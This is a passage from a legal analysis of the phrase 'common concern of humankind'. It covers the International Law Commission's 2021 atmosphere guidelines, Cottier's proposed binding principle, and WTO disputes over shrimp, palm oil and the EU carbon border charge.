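| Final text, 2021 | Atmospheric pollution and atmospheric degradation | "a common concern of humankind" | Preamble |

### What the 2021 commentary allows

In the commentary to the final text, the International Law Commission explains that the phrase "common concern of humankind" reflects a concern of the entire international community "that all may be affected". It notes that scholars disagree about the concept's scope, content and consequences. According to the Commission, the expression identifies a problem that requires cooperation from the entire international community, but its inclusion "does not create, as such, rights and obligations". In particular, it does not entail *erga omnes* obligations "in the context of the draft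 guidelines".

This is slightly more than Wood wanted. He had asked for an admission that the phrase meant the same as "pressing concern", and a problem can be pressing without requiring everyone to cooperate. But guideline 8 already obliges states to cooperate "as appropriate", and they have a general duty to cooperate anyway, so the difference matters little in practice.

Two phrases qualify the Commission's statement. "As such" means only that the words do not create duties by themselves. A court could still use them to interpret a duty that comes from another source, which is the ordinary function of a preamble. "In the context of the draft guidelines" limits the statement to the phrase's effect in the Commission's own non-binding text. The Commission took no position on its effect in the climate convention or the Paris Agreement.

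The Commission left open whether states owe an *erga omnes* duty to protect the atmosphere. Guideline 3 of the final text sets out states' obligation to protect it by exercising due diligence to prevent, reduce or control pollution and degradation. Germany and Antigua and Barbuda had both written that this obligation was *erga omnes*, and the commentary records that views differ. The Commission did rule out deriving such a duty from the phrase "common concern of humankind", as Murase had done in 2014. The International Court of Justice went further than the Commission in 2025. In an advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested and which is not itself binding, the Court held that states owe their climate duties under customary law to all states.

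The International Law Commission's commentary on guideline 3 traces the obligation to the 1972 Stockholm Declaration and to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged property in the United States. It mentions common concern only in passing, in a remark about the Paris Agreement.

The final text of 2021 keeps Murase's phrase "common concern of humankind" word for word, but almost none of the legal effect he claimed for it. When he proposed it in 2014, he argued that it defined the legal status of the atmosphere and was certain to lead to enforceable obligations. In the final text it is a recital with a disclaimer attached. Murase himself began the retreat by dropping the broader interpretations in his second report, and it is hard to see how the phrase could have returned otherwise. Members who had feared it could accept it once the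 Commission had explained in the commentary what it did not do.

### Where the phrase was widened

The final recital goes beyond the treaties in one respect. The climate convention applies "common concern" to climate change and its adverse effects. The Commission applied it to all atmospheric degradation, which it had defined to include the loss of the ozone layer, and to atmospheric pollution, which it defined as pollution with significant harmful effects beyond the state of origin. Murase had justified this in 2014 by citing the growing recognition that air pollution and climate change are linked.

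If sulphur dioxide from a power station kills forests in a neighbouring country, the guidelines treat the pollution as a common concern of humankind, even though most people will never notice it. The neighbouring country hardly needs that label, because it has suffered damage itself and can rely on the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm, which the International Law Commission calls firmly established. The Commission considered the same duty "still somewhat unsettled" for global degradation. Common concern could have helped there, since no single neighbour is the obvious victim and someone has to be entitled to complain, but the disclaimer in the commentary prevents it from doing so.

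### Criticism of the project

Many of the critics thought that the 2013 understanding had done more damage than any choice of words. According to the International Law Commission, Charles Jalloh, a member from Sierra Leone, called it "a type of self-inflicted wound" in the April debate and said the Commission had restricted itself just when it needed flexibility. Belgium wrote that the narrow scope undermined the guidelines' value and could even suggest that the international community cared little about clear agreements on the atmosphere. The Netherlands, an early doubter, now found the restrictions poorly justified. It also complained that the Commission remained extremely vague about the atmosphere's legal status, which Murase's original guideline 3 had been meant to settle.

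The United States had the opposite complaint, that the project might hinder negotiations, and it asked the Commission not to adopt the guidelines. It wrote that guideline 3, on the best reading, only required states to comply with rules that already applied to them, and so added nothing to existing law. If that is true of the central obligation, it is even more clearly true of a recital that creates no obligations.

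Murase wanted to delete the recital recalling the 2013 understanding, but Wood strongly opposed this. The recital was kept in a shorter form that no longer mentions filling gaps. The final preamble calls the atmosphere's problems a common concern of humankind and, five recitals later, recalls that the guidelines were not meant to impose new rules or principles on existing treaty regimes.

The Commission sent the text to the General Assembly in 2021. It asked the Assembly to annex the guidelines to a resolution, but only to commend the commentaries to the attention of states. *Guidelines on the protection of the atmosphere*, the Assembly's draft resolution of that November, reproduces the common concern recital in its annex. The Commission says its guidelines "are to be read together with the commentaries", but someone who reads only the resolution will not learn that the phrase "common concern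 of humankind" creates no rights or obligations.

The Institute of International Law (2025), an association of scholars, cites the guidelines in the preamble to a resolution. It describes them as addressing transboundary air pollution and "global concerns regarding atmospheric degradation". The Institute uses the word "concern" only for the global problem, whereas the Commission had extended it to both.

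## The proposal to turn common concern into a binding principle

In 2021, a group of scholars in Bern published the fullest argument that "common concern of humankind" should create rights and obligations by itself. The International Law Commission explained the same year that it creates none. Thomas Cottier, a former Swiss trade negotiator who has chaired dispute panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO), wants common concern to become a general principle of international law. States would then have to cooperate on a recognised problem, act on it at home and put pressure on states that did neither.

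Cottier, Aerni and colleagues sketched how the idea could apply to climate change in *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change* (2014). The Swiss National Science Foundation then funded a four-year project that tested the idea in other fields, and Cottier and Ahmad collected the results in *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law* (2021).

### Why consent falls short

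Cottier regards reciprocity as the basis of successful agreements, but it is missing when a government closes its coal plants. That government bears the whole cost, while every country benefits, including those that keep their plants open. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others. International law does little to correct this, because it binds states mainly through their consent. Ahmad (2021) observes in *WTO Law and Trade Policy Reform for Low-Carbon Technology Diffusion* that global rules can go only as far as the least willing participant will accept.

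Cottier and colleagues' principle is a proposal for new law. They conceded in 2014 that recognising a common concern does not in itself oblige anyone to act on it, and that such recognition so far implied only a general obligation to cooperate.

### Which problems would qualify

For Cottier, a common concern must first be a real problem that crosses borders and that two or more states can solve only by acting together. A polluted river would pass that test, so he also requires that the problem be likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare. Ahmad explains that "peace" includes the basic conditions for human society as well as the absence of war. He also excludes mere coordination, such as agreeing on a technical standard, and tasks that one country can do for everyone, such as space research.

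A smaller problem can qualify as a common concern if it is part of a larger one. Ahmad does not regard technology transfer in general as a common concern, but he includes the slow spread of low-carbon technology to poorer countries because it holds back action on climate change.

Cottier relies on a process of "claims and responses", rather than a court or agency, to decide which problems qualify. Somebody claims that a problem is a common concern, and governments accept the claim, reject it or ignore it. If enough of them accept it over time, the principle could become customary law for that problem. Ahmad admits that political approval has so far determined which problems carry the label, and hopes that a fixed threshold will leave less to political convenience, though the same governments would apply it. The International Law Commission's eight years of work on the atmosphere are a fair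 example of claims and responses. At the end of that work, governments had the label but had not taken on the duties.

### The three duties

The duty to cooperate would be stricter than the existing duty to make a good-faith effort. States would have to consult and negotiate openly, set up suitable institutions and carry out their agreements on time. They would also have to address the problem in related areas of law, for example by dealing with climate change at the WTO. Ahmad argues that taking part in talks is not enough, and that the talks must end by specifying who will do what. This requirement would be hard to enforce, because when talks among nearly 200 governments fail, it is seldom clear which of them broke the law.

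The duty Cottier calls "homework" would require each state to take adequate steps within its own jurisdiction, as far as its resources allow. This resembles the due diligence that states already owe in preventing environmental harm, but Cottier would derive it from the common concern itself. It would therefore also bind a country that had never joined the climate or biodiversity convention.

The duty to secure compliance is the most ambitious of the three because it concerns what other states do. A competition authority can already act against a foreign cartel that raises domestic prices. Cottier's principle would allow action against foreign conduct without any such domestic effect, as long as it harmed the common concern. A government could restrict goods from a highly polluting foreign factory even if the pollution did no particular damage to its own territory.

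In 2014 Cottier and colleagues were confident only that the principle would permit such action. They considered an obligation to intervene a major step beyond a right to do so, and they limited trade measures to what WTO law allows. Under that version, the principle would add little to what a state may do about imports and would mainly oblige it to use trade rights it already had.

The later version extends the duty to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes in response to another state's breach. Ahmad acknowledges that the rules on who counts as an injured state would first have to change. Cottier prefers a duty to a right because states tend to use a right only when it suits their political and economic interests. But Ahmad places the duty on "willing and able actors", and a duty that binds only the willing would not solve that problem.

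Cottier's best evidence that unilateral pressure can lead to cooperation is the European Union's decision to include foreign airlines in its emissions trading scheme. Other governments objected strongly and the EU withdrew the measure for flights from abroad, but the dispute led to negotiations at the International Civil Aviation Organization. However, the EU achieved this without a binding principle of common concern.

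### Limits on the use of pressure

A state could take countermeasures only as a last resort. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and open to review by a court, and the state would have to give notice and act transparently. Ahmad adds that countermeasures may target a state that refuses to act out of self-interest, but not one that lacks the capacity to act. Wealthier states would also owe support to states that could not comply on their own.

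The working paper is less generous on common but differentiated responsibilities. Cottier and colleagues thought that past emissions could not remain the only basis for dividing the work, because emerging economies now emit so much. They suggested that a country's obligations should grow with its competitiveness and level of development, regardless of its past emissions. The least developed countries would keep lighter duties. An emerging economy could reasonably object that this would excuse the countries that industrialised first from much of their responsibility.

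### Uses beyond the environment

The 2021 volume applies the principle to low-carbon technology, ocean plastic, human rights sanctions, migration, monetary and financial stability, and inequality of income and wealth within states. Cottier also mentions food security, cyberspace and big data as fields for later work. Cottier and Ahmad expect the principle's effects to differ by field. It would mainly start cooperation on migration and inequality, which have few international rules, and strengthen enforcement in human rights, where the rules are well developed.

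Low-carbon technology shows how the duties would work together. Take a developing country whose cement industry needs cleaner kilns that foreign companies make:

- **Cooperation.** Governments would strengthen the technology bodies under the Paris Agreement and also change trade rules. *Policy Agenda for the Diffusion of Low-Carbon Technologies*, an article that applies the doctrine, recommends better market access to lower the cost of the equipment, and measures on production methods to raise demand for it.
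- **Action at home.** A country that makes the kilns could support their export with public credit, and could put a price on carbon so that cleaner cement had an advantage. The importing country would remove its own obstacles to the technology.
- **Pressure.** If a country with the technology refused to help, others could in theory impose trade sanctions on it.

The last step, sanctions, is the weakest. Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025) point out in *Sovereignty Strikes Back* that the economies large enough to impose effective sanctions are also the main source of low-carbon technology, so they would have to punish themselves or one another. Ahmad and Bogdanova instead consider sanctions against countries that are wilfully slow to adopt the technology, perhaps under the WTO exception for an "emergency in international relations". That exception gives governments almost unlimited freedom, so the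 principle of common concern would add a requirement to act proportionately and take account of a country's level of development.

Human rights sanctions are a better fit for the duty to secure compliance. It is debatable whether a state that has suffered no injury may take countermeasures against a government for abusing its own people. Bogdanova's *Unilateral Sanctions in International Law and the Enforcement of Human Rights* uses common concern to set conditions under which it could. The abuses would have to be grave and systematic enough to threaten peace, for example by driving large numbers of refugees abroad, and the government must have refused both to cooperate and to end them. Common concern would then allow a state to do something that might otherwise be unlawful, a stronger legal effect than the phrase has had in any treaty that contains it.

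In monetary policy, by contrast, unilateral measures currently have very little role, according to Ahmad's account of Satragno's research. *Monetary Stability as a Common Concern in International Law* (Satragno, 2022) treats monetary stability as a global public good to protect at every level of government.

### Objections

States have not accepted the duty to secure compliance, either in treaties or as custom. The working paper's closest precedent is the responsibility to protect civilians from mass atrocities, which Cottier and colleagues thought NATO had put into practice when it intervened in Libya in 2011. But the UN Security Council had authorised the use of force, so the intervention is poor evidence for a duty to act without such approval. Ahmad and Bogdanova accept that their account of human rights sanctions describes the law as it ought to be, but argue that principles develop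 gradually and that scholars have always helped to shape them. That is a good reason to write the book, but it does not give a court a reason to apply the duty now.

Cottier says that his principle respects consent because no state has to subscribe, but the states most likely to refuse are the free riders it is supposed to reach. A state does not breach a duty it has never accepted, and without a breach other states have no grounds for countermeasures. Even if the principle became customary international law, a state that had persistently objected from the start would be exempt. Cottier argues that sovereignty includes a responsibility for citizens' welfare, which now depends partly on solving shared problems. This argument may persuade governments that they ought to join, but it does not show that the principle binds those that stay out.

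Critics also fear that powerful states would decide what counts as a common concern and then enforce their own preferences. Cottier and colleagues anticipated the charge of imperialism and disguised protectionism. They admitted that the principle would encourage some protectionism, but replied that WTO panels routinely separate legitimate measures from illegitimate ones. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2014, because the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 and a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. Ahmad himself urges "abundant caution" in asking powerful states to act alone. The power to act alone is also unequal, because a small island state can hardly hurt a large economy by restricting its exports.

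A principle that covers everything from plastic waste to exchange rates may constrain nobody. Stoll, French and Suttle (2021), in *The Doctrinal Approach of Common Concern*, comments printed in the Cambridge volume, questioned its thresholds, feasibility and novelty. Cottier replies that principles are general by nature and that each field will produce its own detailed rules. Sustainable development works in roughly this way. But if the duties vary so much between fields, a government that accepts the principle cannot tell what it has agreed to. Sceptics in the International Law Commission had raised the same objection about the atmosphere.

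Cedric Ryngaert, Claus Zimmermann and Krista Nadakavukaren Schefer were more favourable. In remarks that appear in *Extraterritoriality and Common Concern*, they largely supported the project and considered the duty to act its most important aspect, although it is also the one with the least support in existing law.

### More modest readings

Jutta Brunnée thinks common concern should lead to cooperative help with compliance rather than enforcement from above. According to Ahmad, she warns that self-help by individual states can be confrontational and can erode the climate regime's legitimacy over time. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for developed countries, gives some support to this caution, since strict duties can drive states out of a treaty.

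Duncan French reads "common concern" as taking a problem out of the "conceit of an exclusive domestic domain" and making it a matter of global interest. He requires broad agreement that the problem affects humanity at large, including future generations. But he warns against underestimating sovereignty as a defence against internationalism that others try to impose. French and other scholars also point out that even a duty owed to all states does not automatically give any of them access to a court.

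Ahmad objects that the cooperative approach has not produced enough action on climate change, and he concludes that the law should allow something stronger. He is right that there has been too little action, but it does not follow that sanctions would produce more. Brunnée's and French's readings are much better than Cottier's at explaining what states have done with the phrase.

### The doctrine since 2021

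Ahmad and Bogdanova, both former doctoral students of Cottier, reassessed the doctrine in a chapter they wrote in 2024. They found that world affairs had moved away from it, towards subsidy races, wars of aggression and a stronger insistence on sovereignty, but concluded that the doctrine was more relevant than ever. They count acceptance of common concern as progress and resistance to it as a normal stage in its development, so it is difficult to see what would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

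Ahmad and Bogdanova also cite a 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, in a case brought by a group of older Swiss women against Switzerland. The court drew on the recognition of climate change as a common concern, and Ahmad and Bogdanova credit the phrase with helping associations gain standing to bring climate cases. That would be a real legal effect, but it helps people sue their own government and does not support any of Cottier's three duties between states.

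Governments that trade emission reductions under article 6 of the Paris Agreement must report how each arrangement reflects the recital on common concern and human rights. Ahmad and Bogdanova describe this as turning common concern into a strict reporting obligation. But the obligation comes from a decision of the treaty's parties and only requires governments to describe what they are doing.

In March 2024 Switzerland relied on common concern in its written statement to the International Court of Justice to argue for a wider reading of the duty to prevent harm. The Court's 2025 opinion made the principle less necessary for climate change in one respect, because it held that states already owe climate duties to all other states under customary law. The opinion did not establish a duty to impose sanctions on states that fail to meet those duties.

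Ahmad and Bogdanova expect governments to take more unilateral trade measures in the name of the climate, and worry that common concern will become an excuse for protectionism. They therefore emphasise prior cooperation, proportionality and fairness to poorer states. Cottier wanted the principle to make reluctant governments act, but its more immediate use may be to restrain governments that are already taking unilateral measures.

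## Trade measures on shrimp, palm oil and carbon

Governments have used trade measures to influence conduct abroad without a binding principle of common concern. The United States banned shrimp from countries whose trawlers drowned sea turtles. The European Union limited the use of palm oil in motor fuel because expanding its cultivation can lead to tropical deforestation. Since January 2026 it has also put a carbon price on imported steel, cement and several other goods. Exporting countries challenged all three measures at the WTO. These disputes are a good test of whether "common concern" can justify one state's action against conduct in another, because the defending government had good reason to use any argument that might work.

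### The rules and the exceptions

The WTO's main treaty on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). As Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, a member must treat all its trading partners equally and may not favour domestic goods over imports. It may not charge duties above its promised limits, and article XI generally prohibits import bans and quotas.

A trade measure that depends on how a product was made can easily break one of these rules. Frozen shrimp look and taste the same whichever net caught them, so a country that admits some and refuses others based on the net needs a legal justification.

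Article XX supplies the excuses. It lists grounds on which a member may depart from the other rules, and three of them matter for the environment:

- Paragraph (a) covers measures necessary to protect public morals.
- Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health.
- Paragraph (g) covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption.

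The measure must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. A country may not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. A well-designed measure can still fail because of how officials apply it.

Article XX does not mention common concern, and it does not specify where the animals or resources must be. In 1991 a GATT panel considered an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins. It held that paragraphs (b) and (g) covered only animals and resources within the importing country's jurisdiction. GATT's members never adopted the report. If the panel's view had prevailed, a government that wanted to protect animals elsewhere would have needed another legal basis, and common concern would have been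 an obvious candidate.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

Sea turtles drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch fitted into the net, lets most of them out. The United States required the device on its own trawlers, and a 1989 law banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles. The ban at first applied to the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, but after an American court ruling it covered the whole world from May 1996.

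India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO about American trade measures on shrimp. Musto and Redgwell describe the measures as unilateral, since they applied American standards of turtle protection to shrimp caught outside American waters. The WTO's Appellate Body decided the case in *United States* (1998).

The complainants argued that "exhaustible natural resources" meant resources such as minerals, because animals reproduce. The Appellate Body disagreed. It relied on the preamble of the WTO agreement to hold that the term's meaning evolves, and it looked to environmental treaties for the modern meaning. The Law of the Sea Convention and the biodiversity convention both treat living things as resources. The convention on trade in endangered species lists all seven species of sea turtle as threatened with extinction, which showed that they were exhaustible.

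The Appellate Body used these treaties even though the United States had ratified neither the Law of the Sea Convention nor the biodiversity convention. It treated them as evidence of what words mean, so it mattered little who was bound by them. A treaty's preamble could be used as the same kind of evidence, and this is probably the most realistic way for "common concern" to enter a trade case.

The Appellate Body declined to decide whether paragraph (g) has an implied jurisdictional limit. It found only that there was a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States, because the species concerned migrate and all of them occur in American waters. Not every turtle that drowned off Thailand would have entered those waters, but the link was still to species that the United States could partly claim as its own. If the Appellate Body had relied on common concern, it would not have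 needed to consider whether the turtles occurred in American waters.

#### Why the ban failed and then passed

The shrimp ban fell within paragraph (g) of article XX but failed under the article's chapeau. The Appellate Body accepted that making market access depend on the exporting country's policies may be a common feature of measures under article XX. It objected to how the United States had applied the ban.

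| Fault in 1998 | Position by 2001 |
|---|---|
| Exporting countries in practice had to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States | A programme comparable in effectiveness was enough |
| The ban kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used an excluder device | Individual shipments caught with the device could enter |
| The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but had not negotiated seriously with the complainants | It had made serious efforts to negotiate with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia |
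| Officials refused certification without a hearing or written reasons | Officials gave notice and reasons, and governments could respond |

The United States had also given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants about four months.

The United States kept the ban but rewrote the guidelines, and Malaysia sued again. In *United States* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body found for the United States. The change in the first row of the table was important because, according to the passage reproduced by IATP, an American policy institute, requiring comparable effectiveness gives the exporting country "sufficient latitude", whereas requiring it to adopt essentially the same programme does not.

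Malaysia also argued that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before it could impose a ban. The Appellate Body required only serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate one. If a concluded agreement were necessary, any negotiating party could veto the measure by refusing to sign.

This is quite close to what Cottier later proposed, with cooperation first and unilateral action afterwards under conditions. The Appellate Body reached this position by interpreting the words "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". In 1998, to support the view that states should cooperate over migratory animals, it quoted article 5 of the biodiversity convention, on cooperation, rather than the recital on common concern. It also quoted principle 12 of the Rio Declaration, which discourages unilateral action. The environmental texts therefore helped the United States bring turtles within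 the exception, and then helped the complainants show that the United States had used the exception badly.

### Palm oil and forests abroad

Unlike the shrimp dispute, the palm oil dispute did not involve migrating animals. It concerned the EU's 2018 renewable energy directive, which set a target of 14% renewable energy in transport. Fuel made from food and feed crops could supply at most 7%, and fuel from crops with a high risk of "indirect land use change", which in practice meant palm oil, would stop counting towards the target by 2030.

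When a European fuel company buys vegetable oil that people used to eat, the demand for food remains, so a farmer somewhere else clears forest to grow more oil crops, and the trees and soil release carbon dioxide. The farmer may never have sold anything to Europe. This effect is called indirect land use change, and its emissions can cancel the benefit of replacing diesel with a crop-based fuel.

Malaysia and Indonesia brought separate complaints. In the Malaysian case, reported in the WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), Malaysia argued that nobody can observe indirect land use change or trace it to a particular shipment. It also argued that the policy could make matters worse, because if Europeans burned rapeseed oil instead, other oil would have to replace it as food, and oil palms yield more oil per hectare than other crops. Malaysia also had a good debating point,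 because the EU had called its measures "a drop in the ocean" of world palm oil production when it denied that they restricted trade, while defending them as necessary for the climate.

The panel still found that the measures could make a material contribution to their aim. It did not ask the EU to measure the effect. It reasoned that for a global problem such as climate change, the contribution of one member's measure cannot depend on its quantitative impact on the whole world. A "genuine relationship of ends and means" was enough. The ruling helps any government that acts alone, because its opponents can nearly always show that the effect on global temperature is negligible.

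The panel also stressed that the EU had aimed the measures at its own demand for biofuel and was correcting a side effect of its own policy. Malaysia could still grow palm oil and sell it to Europe as food. This weakens the dispute as an example of action against foreign conduct, although the classification of palm oil as high-risk depended on what farmers did abroad.

*European Union*, the WTO report on Indonesia's complaint, lists eight alternatives that Indonesia suggested to the EU's measures. One was for the EU to cut emissions within its own territory. Another was technical and financial support for Indonesia's efforts to preserve its forests, roughly what developing countries had wanted from the biodiversity convention. The panel did not accept that any of the eight made the EU's measures unnecessary.

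#### Whether common concern helped the EU

*Biofuelling up*, an article on the two reports, finds that the panels used international climate law to establish a "sufficient nexus" between the EU and the aim of limiting these emissions. This is the closest that common concern has come to contributing to the reasoning in a trade case, since the climate convention and the Paris Agreement both contain the phrase. The concept could support the view that the EU has a legitimate interest in forest fires in Borneo.

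But the nexus does not depend on calling climate change a common concern. Carbon dioxide emitted in Borneo mixes into the shared atmosphere and warms Belgium too, which is a closer connection than the one between the United States and a turtle in the Bay of Bengal. The panel in the Malaysian case did not rely on common concern in the part of its report that weighs whether the measures were necessary. In that part of the report, it described the EU as arguing that climate change, biodiversity and related moral concerns were values "embedded into its constitutional fabric". The EU's emphasis on its own constitutional values over humankind's interest suggests that it may not have considered common concern a strong legal argument.

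The EU lost on the details because it had not reviewed in time the data it used to decide which crops were high-risk, and because the scheme under which individual producers could show that their crop was low-risk had flaws. The panel accepted the aim of the measures but faulted their administration, as had happened with shrimp. The Inquirer's *WTO panel rules in EU's favor in Malaysia palm oil dispute* reported the first ruling as a victory for the EU, with deficiencies in how it had prepared, published and administered the measures.

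Correcting these faults has been slow. In March 2026 Indonesia asked the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), in which all members sit, for permission to retaliate. The EU responded under the provision that sends disputed requests to arbitration, according to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026), from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The European Commission adopted amendments on 10 April, but the European Parliament objected to them on 8 July, so they could not take effect in September as planned.

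### The carbon border charge

Companies in the EU's Emissions Trading System must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A steelmaker that must buy allowances may lose business to a foreign competitor that pays nothing for its emissions, and the pollution then moves abroad instead of falling. The EU calls this carbon leakage. For years it dealt with this by giving exposed industries most of their allowances free.

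The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is meant to replace the free allowances. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report the emissions from making their goods. For goods imported since 1 January 2026, they must also buy certificates. These go on sale in February 2027, and their price follows that of EU allowances.

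Take one tonne of steel whose production released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and assume a certificate price of €80. The full charge would be €160. In the early years the importer pays much less, because EU producers still receive free allowances and the importer gets an equivalent deduction. If the free allowance for this kind of steel is 1.4 tonnes before the phase-out, and stays at that level, the schedule that the EU adopted in 2023 gives these results:

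| | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the free allowance that remains | 97.5% | 51.5% | 0% |
| Emissions free of charge (tonnes) | 1.365 | 0.721 | 0 |
| Emissions the importer pays for (tonnes) | 0.635 | 1.279 | 2 |
| Charge per tonne of steel | €50.80 | €102.32 | €160 |

A European steelmaker with the same emissions would pay the same amount for its allowances. If the foreign producer has paid a carbon price of €10 per tonne at home, the importer can deduct it, and the charge in 2034 falls to €140. An exporting country therefore has an incentive to tax the carbon itself and keep the money.

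Importers who cannot provide verified data have to use default values, which are usually higher than a plant's real emissions. The charge is also likely to cover more products. In 2026 the EU's member governments agreed to push for this and for closing loopholes, according to a Council statement republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group. They still had to negotiate the changes with the European Parliament.

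#### Russia's case

Russia requested WTO consultations over the EU's carbon border charge in May 2025. In the request, quoted in S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025), it denied that the charge was "a genuine environmental measure" and called it discriminatory and highly restrictive. Russia relies on the GATT and on the WTO agreements on subsidies and import licensing, according to the Climate Litigation Database. It challenges features including the default values, the way importers calculate emissions, and the rules on certification and verification (Squire Patton Boggs, *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*).

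The complaint about subsidies concerns the free allowances. Garg explains that a sector qualifies if a score combining its emissions and its trade with other countries exceeds 0.2. Exports count towards the score, so Russia argues that the allowances partly reward exporting, which WTO law prohibits.

The EU refused the consultations and objected to a panel at the WTO meeting of July 2026. Its explanation, in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), was mostly about the war in Ukraine. The EU said that it had suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security, and that Russia could not expect to use WTO rules to improve its access to the EU market. In one sentence it assured other members that the charge was a climate policy tool, designed to be even-handed and to comply with WTO rules, but it did not appeal to common concern.

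A member can block a first request for a panel but not a second (dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026), and the WTO set up the panel on 25 September. The EU will take part but will deal only with the panel, not directly with Russia (EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request*, 2026).

This case is poorly suited to settling the larger question. The panel may have to spend much of its time on the security argument, and the losing side could block the result by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. But other countries are watching the case closely. bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026), a Thai newspaper report, lists 18 WTO members that have reserved the right to take part as third parties. They include China, India, Brazil and the United States, which can now present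 their views without suing.

If the charge breaks one of the basic rules, the EU will need to justify it under article XX, and the shrimp rulings suggest where that defence is vulnerable. The EU gives credit for a carbon price that a foreign producer has paid, but not for the cost of meeting strict regulations. If India made its steelworks install cleaner furnaces but did not tax their carbon, it could argue that its policy was "comparable in effectiveness" and that the EU was insisting on its own method. The EU could reply that the cleaner furnaces would reduce the charge anyway, because it depends on actual emissions. That reply seems fairly good where the importer can verify the data, but much weaker where default values apply.

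### The objections in the climate talks

China and India belong to both BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and BASIC, in which they coordinate with Brazil and South Africa on climate. S&P Global notes that both groups have criticised the EU's carbon border charge. They object to it as protectionist and as inconsistent with common but differentiated responsibilities, since the EU charges the same price for a tonne of carbon dioxide from rich and poor countries and keeps the revenue. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* finds that the charge is compatible with WTO law overall but does not properly address differentiated responsibilities, and recommends special treatment for the least developed countries.

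Opponents of such measures can cite two texts from 1992. Under Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration, which is not binding, states should avoid unilateral action on environmental problems outside the importing country's jurisdiction, and measures against global problems should rest on international consensus "as far as possible". Article 3.5 of the climate convention is part of a binding treaty, but it also uses "should". It supports an open international economic system and applies the language of the GATT chapeau to measures against climate change, "including unilateral ones".

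Those three words subject unilateral measures to a test, which implies that some will pass it. The Appellate Body read principle 12 similarly in 2001, as a preference for agreement rather than a ban on acting without it.

The preamble to the climate convention contains the phrase "common concern of humankind", which supporters of unilateral action would like to use, but article 3.5 limits such action. A lawyer who cited the preamble to defend a carbon charge would invite the other side to cite article 3.5, which is more specific and carries more weight because it is in the body of the treaty.

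Developing countries have tried for several years to get the climate conferences to discuss trade-restrictive unilateral measures. China asked for an agenda item on behalf of the BASIC countries at Baku in 2024. A larger group of developing countries, including China and India, asked again at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil. The Brazilian presidency moved the question into separate consultations so that the conference could adopt its agenda and begin.

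The final decision at Belém repeated the substance of article 3.5. It also set up three dialogues on trade and international cooperation, at the mid-year sessions of 2026, 2027 and 2028, with the WTO and other organisations taking part, and a high-level event in 2028 to exchange experience. The decision neither condemned nor approved the EU's charge. Developing countries gained a regular place to complain, while the EU avoided a ruling on its policy by a body in which it could easily be outnumbered. No decision was scheduled for the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, five months after the first dialogue.

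All these governments had accepted in 1992 that climate change was a common concern of humankind. An Indian negotiator can cite this as a reason to address it by agreement, without tariffs on steel. A European negotiator can reply that a common concern gives every country an interest in the emissions of an Indian steelworks. The phrase supports either position, but article 3.5 at least identifies the question they should be arguing about.

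### How much the phrase added to the existing exceptions

In the shrimp and palm oil disputes, the governments' legal permission came from article XX, or the similar test in the WTO's agreement on technical regulations. Common concern did not decide any of the rulings. The United States won in 2001 because turtles are an exhaustible resource with a connection to American waters, and because it had stopped discriminating. The palm oil panels upheld the EU's aim because biofuel demand is linked to emissions.

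The phrase is most useful for helping to show that a government's aim is genuine, although the climate treaties as a whole already show this. If nearly every state has declared climate change a common concern, an exporter will find it harder to dismiss a climate measure as a protectionist invention. The Malaysian panel called the fight against climate change a key objective of current international and domestic efforts, but it could have concluded this from the emission targets alone.

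The phrase "common concern" would matter more for harm that stays inside one country. If another country banned timber imports from the valley in the earlier example to save the beetle that lives only there, it might be unable to show any physical connection with the beetle. Common concern could then provide the missing nexus.

Even there, the importing country may be able to use the public morals exception. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the EU could in principle ban seal products under this exception because its citizens objected to the cruelty of seal hunts, most of which took place abroad. The ban still failed under the chapeau, like the first shrimp ban. A government could make the same argument about the beetle if its public cared enough. Because this argument depends on the morals of the importing country's own people, it is easier to prove than an interest of humankind,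 but also easier to abuse.

Cottier and colleagues wanted common concern to limit unilateral trade measures as well as justify them. The chapeau already limits them with some success, since it forced the United States to negotiate with Asian governments and accept methods other than its own. Common concern might add a stronger duty to take account of a poor country's means, which the GATT barely addresses. The countries that object to the carbon charge already call that duty common but differentiated responsibilities, and it is in the numbered articles of the climate convention.

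## The climate as a commons, a public good and a common concern

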